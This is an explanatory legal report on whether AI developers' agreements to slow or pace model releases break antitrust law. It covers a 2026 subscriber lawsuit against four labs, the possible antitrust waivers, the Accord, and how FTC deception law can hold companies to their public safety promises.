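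Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice over NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, and victims of an air strike on Belgrade's television station sued the alliance's European members at the European Court of Human Rights. France and some other members argued that NATO, a separate legal person, had carried out the campaign, so they were not responsible. But NATO decides by consensus, and any of them could have withheld its consent in NATO's council. If the argument had succeeded, the victims would have had nobody to sue, because neither court can hear a case against NATO.

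Both courts dismissed the cases on other grounds, without ruling on the argument. The European court held in 2001 that the victims were outside the members' jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice held in 2004 that Yugoslavia had not been entitled to sue there.

In a later case, decided in 2013, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held the Dutch state, a member of the United Nations, liable for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995. The troops were serving under the United Nations, but the court held that a state and an organisation can both be responsible for the same act, and that the Dutch government had effective control over the troops' act of sending the men out.

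Some of this reasoning also applies to companies. A separate legal person protects its members from its debts better than from the consequences of their own conduct, and a member that directs the body has less protection than one that merely follows its decisions. But a company can't claim a state's immunity, and an injured person can usually find an ordinary court with jurisdiction over it.

The comparison with OPEC doesn't hold for the legality of the agreement itself. OPEC's oil ministers can set production quotas, and in 1981 an American appeals court declined to rule on an antitrust case against OPEC. Courts would not show the same deference to companies that agreed on similar quotas.

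### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to fix prices or limit output, courts condemn the agreement without examining its effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits to it.

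An AI developer's output includes how good its models are and how soon customers get them. If four developers agreed to release one new model a year instead of two, a subscriber would get less for the same money. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that pacing agreements can therefore look like agreements to restrict output or slow innovation.

Antitrust authorities have challenged agreements to slow innovation before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls and of jointly delaying their installation. The companies settled without admitting the allegations. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

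Pacing differs from the carmakers' agreement because it would hold back a technology that might endanger people rather than one that protected them. AI developers could argue that customers want safe models and that an agreement which makes models safer improves the product. That argument would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding because low prices might lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

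An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Others on the panel thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. The legal risk may depend largely on how narrow the agreement is. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists, among several forms of cooperation, an agreed pause that begins only if a model crosses a set safety threshold. Developers could defend such a pause more easily than a general limit on the speed of development, because they could point to a particular danger and an end date.

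Section 1 also requires an agreement. Any developer may slow down alone, and all of them may do so at once if each decides for itself. Like Bratman and Gilbert, the law distinguishes acting together from acting alike, and it puts the legal risk on acting together. This gives companies a legitimate reason to prefer parallel promises. A plaintiff would also look for the mutual assurance that would make pacing work in Fudenberg and Koh's model, as evidence of an agreement.

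Even a public invitation to collude can create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that the company would stop a price war if its rival did. The FTC treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. Amodei's essay is importantly different because he openly asked for the government's permission.

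#### Common standards and auditors

Courts are more tolerant of common standards, which help buyers compare products. But rivals risk liability if they use a standard to shut someone out. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners claimed that the American Gas Association had arbitrarily refused its seal of approval, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply fuel for its burners. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. SAFA would face a similar claim if it withheld a certificate without good reason and its founders' cloud businesses then refused to host the uncertified model.

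An auditor hired by one company raises few problems, but one who works for several rivals could become a channel for private information between them. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels shared private room data through common pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas a year earlier, so the law here is unsettled.

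Embedded evaluators would support pacing best by telling each developer how fast its rivals were moving, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places capabilities and release dates among the subjects closest to the line on sharing competitive information. Evaluators could reduce the antitrust risk by reporting only whether a company had stayed within a limit, though someone would still have to set that limit lawfully.

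### The lawsuit over pacing

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their main claim, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), is that the companies agreed to slow their progress and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

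The evidence for an agreement is mostly public: the essay, the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day, and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This evidence looks thin because none of the replies included a promise to slow down. Private messages obtained by court order could strengthen the case or end it.

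The subscribers would also have to prove a loss. In September another federal judge in California dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation. According to Legal 500, the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the deals. AI subscribers would need to show that better models would have reached them sooner, which is hard because Google kept releasing new models that autumn.

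Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, that SpaceXAI had tried to leave the case and move the claims against it to private arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. By mid-November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling is procedural and does not settle whether the companies ever agreed to anything.

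### What a waiver would change

Amodei foresaw the problem and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The effect of such a waiver would depend on who issued it.

| Instrument | Effect on federal authorities | Effect on private lawsuits |
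|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Bars cases over the conduct it covers | Bars them too, if the law is worded to do so |
| Approved agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives the companies a defence | Gives the companies a defence |
| Filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Does not bar cases | Limits damages to actual losses |
| Justice Department business-review letter | States whether the department currently intends to sue | Not binding |
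| Agency guidance | Explains how the agencies expect to act | Not binding, though it may persuade a judge |

The research law in the third row was written to help companies do research together, and it excludes most agreements that restrict what members research on their own. It could cover a joint safety laboratory but probably not an agreement to slow development. A waiver limited to conversations would not cover such an agreement either, even if members reached it during those conversations.

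American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. The laboratories did not agree on what they needed. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

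Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more open. In mid-September he said the administration was considering updating its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, under which companies can generally share technical information about threats. No laboratory had asked him for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly requested much less.

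Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts rejected an exemption but wanted guidance or a prompt business-review letter. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, so the majority is weak evidence. Their reasons are more persuasive: industries have often passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures, and agencies can correct bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. But guidance wouldn't have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit. Only the first two rows of the table offer much protection to a company worried about triple damages from private plaintiffs.

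#### Whether the Accord protects its signatories

The President signed the Accord, but its published terms grant no immunity, and his signature can't create immunity unless a law authorizes it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), large oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and they argued that federal officials had known of the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for getting approval and the companies hadn't followed it.

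The Defense Production Act currently offers such a procedure. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence, subject to government supervision and the Attorney General's approval. No public account of the Accord describes the administration using it.

The Accord's promise to meet regularly to establish standards is the part most likely to need protection. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) identified it as a possible antitrust concern. Agreeing on a common method for testing whether a model can hack would probably be fine, but the presence of officials would not by itself protect an agreement on a minimum gap between releases.

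The Accord may add to companies' legal exposure. On 3 December the Justice Department told companies how it expects them to use AI within existing law, and it cited the Accord in support of rigorous internal controls (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors could therefore use the Accord as a benchmark, although it is voluntary, even for companies that never signed it.

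### When a public promise becomes enforceable

An AI developer can withdraw from a voluntary commitment, but it can't mislead customers about whether it is keeping one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC set out in 1983, it has to show three things:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
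2. Customers who were acting reasonably would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning likely to affect what customers chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. It presumes that claims about safety are material.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced voluntary codes before by holding companies to their public promises. In the 2000s American companies could choose to promise publicly that they would follow a set of European privacy principles called Safe Harbor. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had broken its promise when it launched a social network called Buzz, and Google accepted an order that required outside privacy audits for 20 years. The next year Google paid $22.5 million to settle a claim that it had violated the order.

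Suppose a developer announces in January 2027 that an independent auditor checks its controls, when it has denied the auditor access to its newest model. The FTC could check this claim against the facts because it is specific and about the present. If a bank bought the model partly because of the audit, that would help show that the claim was material. The Accord also refers to building "trust with customers and the public", which makes it harder to argue that the promises were meant only for the President.

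A promise to develop AI "safely" is much harder to enforce, because reasonable people disagree about what it means. A statement that a company "will aim to" hold a board meeting is also much harder to enforce. Missing a deadline may not be deceptive by itself. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never intended to meet the deadline, or kept claiming to follow the commitment after abandoning it. A company that announces in advance that it is dropping a promise has mostly avoided the risk of a deception claim. This part of the law protects honesty rather than safety, so it gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

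Fine print may protect companies less than they hope. In a recent case, customers alleged that Anthropic had advertised subscriptions with "5x or 20x more usage" while a weekly cap kept the real increase lower. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a federal magistrate judge let claims for deceptive advertising and breach of contract proceed, finding the company's disclosures too far removed from its main sales pages to end the case. The dispute is not about safety, but a developer that advertises a strict safety limit and puts the exception for careless rivals in an appendix could run into the same difficulty.

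Private plaintiffs can also sue over statements made outside advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters, and a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued, alleging that these contained false statements. California's highest court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political debate. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were false. California has since required most people who bring such cases to have lost money or property, so a subscriber might be able to sue over a false safety claim, but a worried citizen could not.

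The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 it has had more trouble winning refunds. It can obtain an order against the company and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. But it may choose not to bring a case. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on what AI companies promise about their products, but Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* describes the policy's main concern as chatbots that companies secretly steer towards a political ideology. Nothing in the law would stop the FTC from applying the same test to a false claim about an audit.
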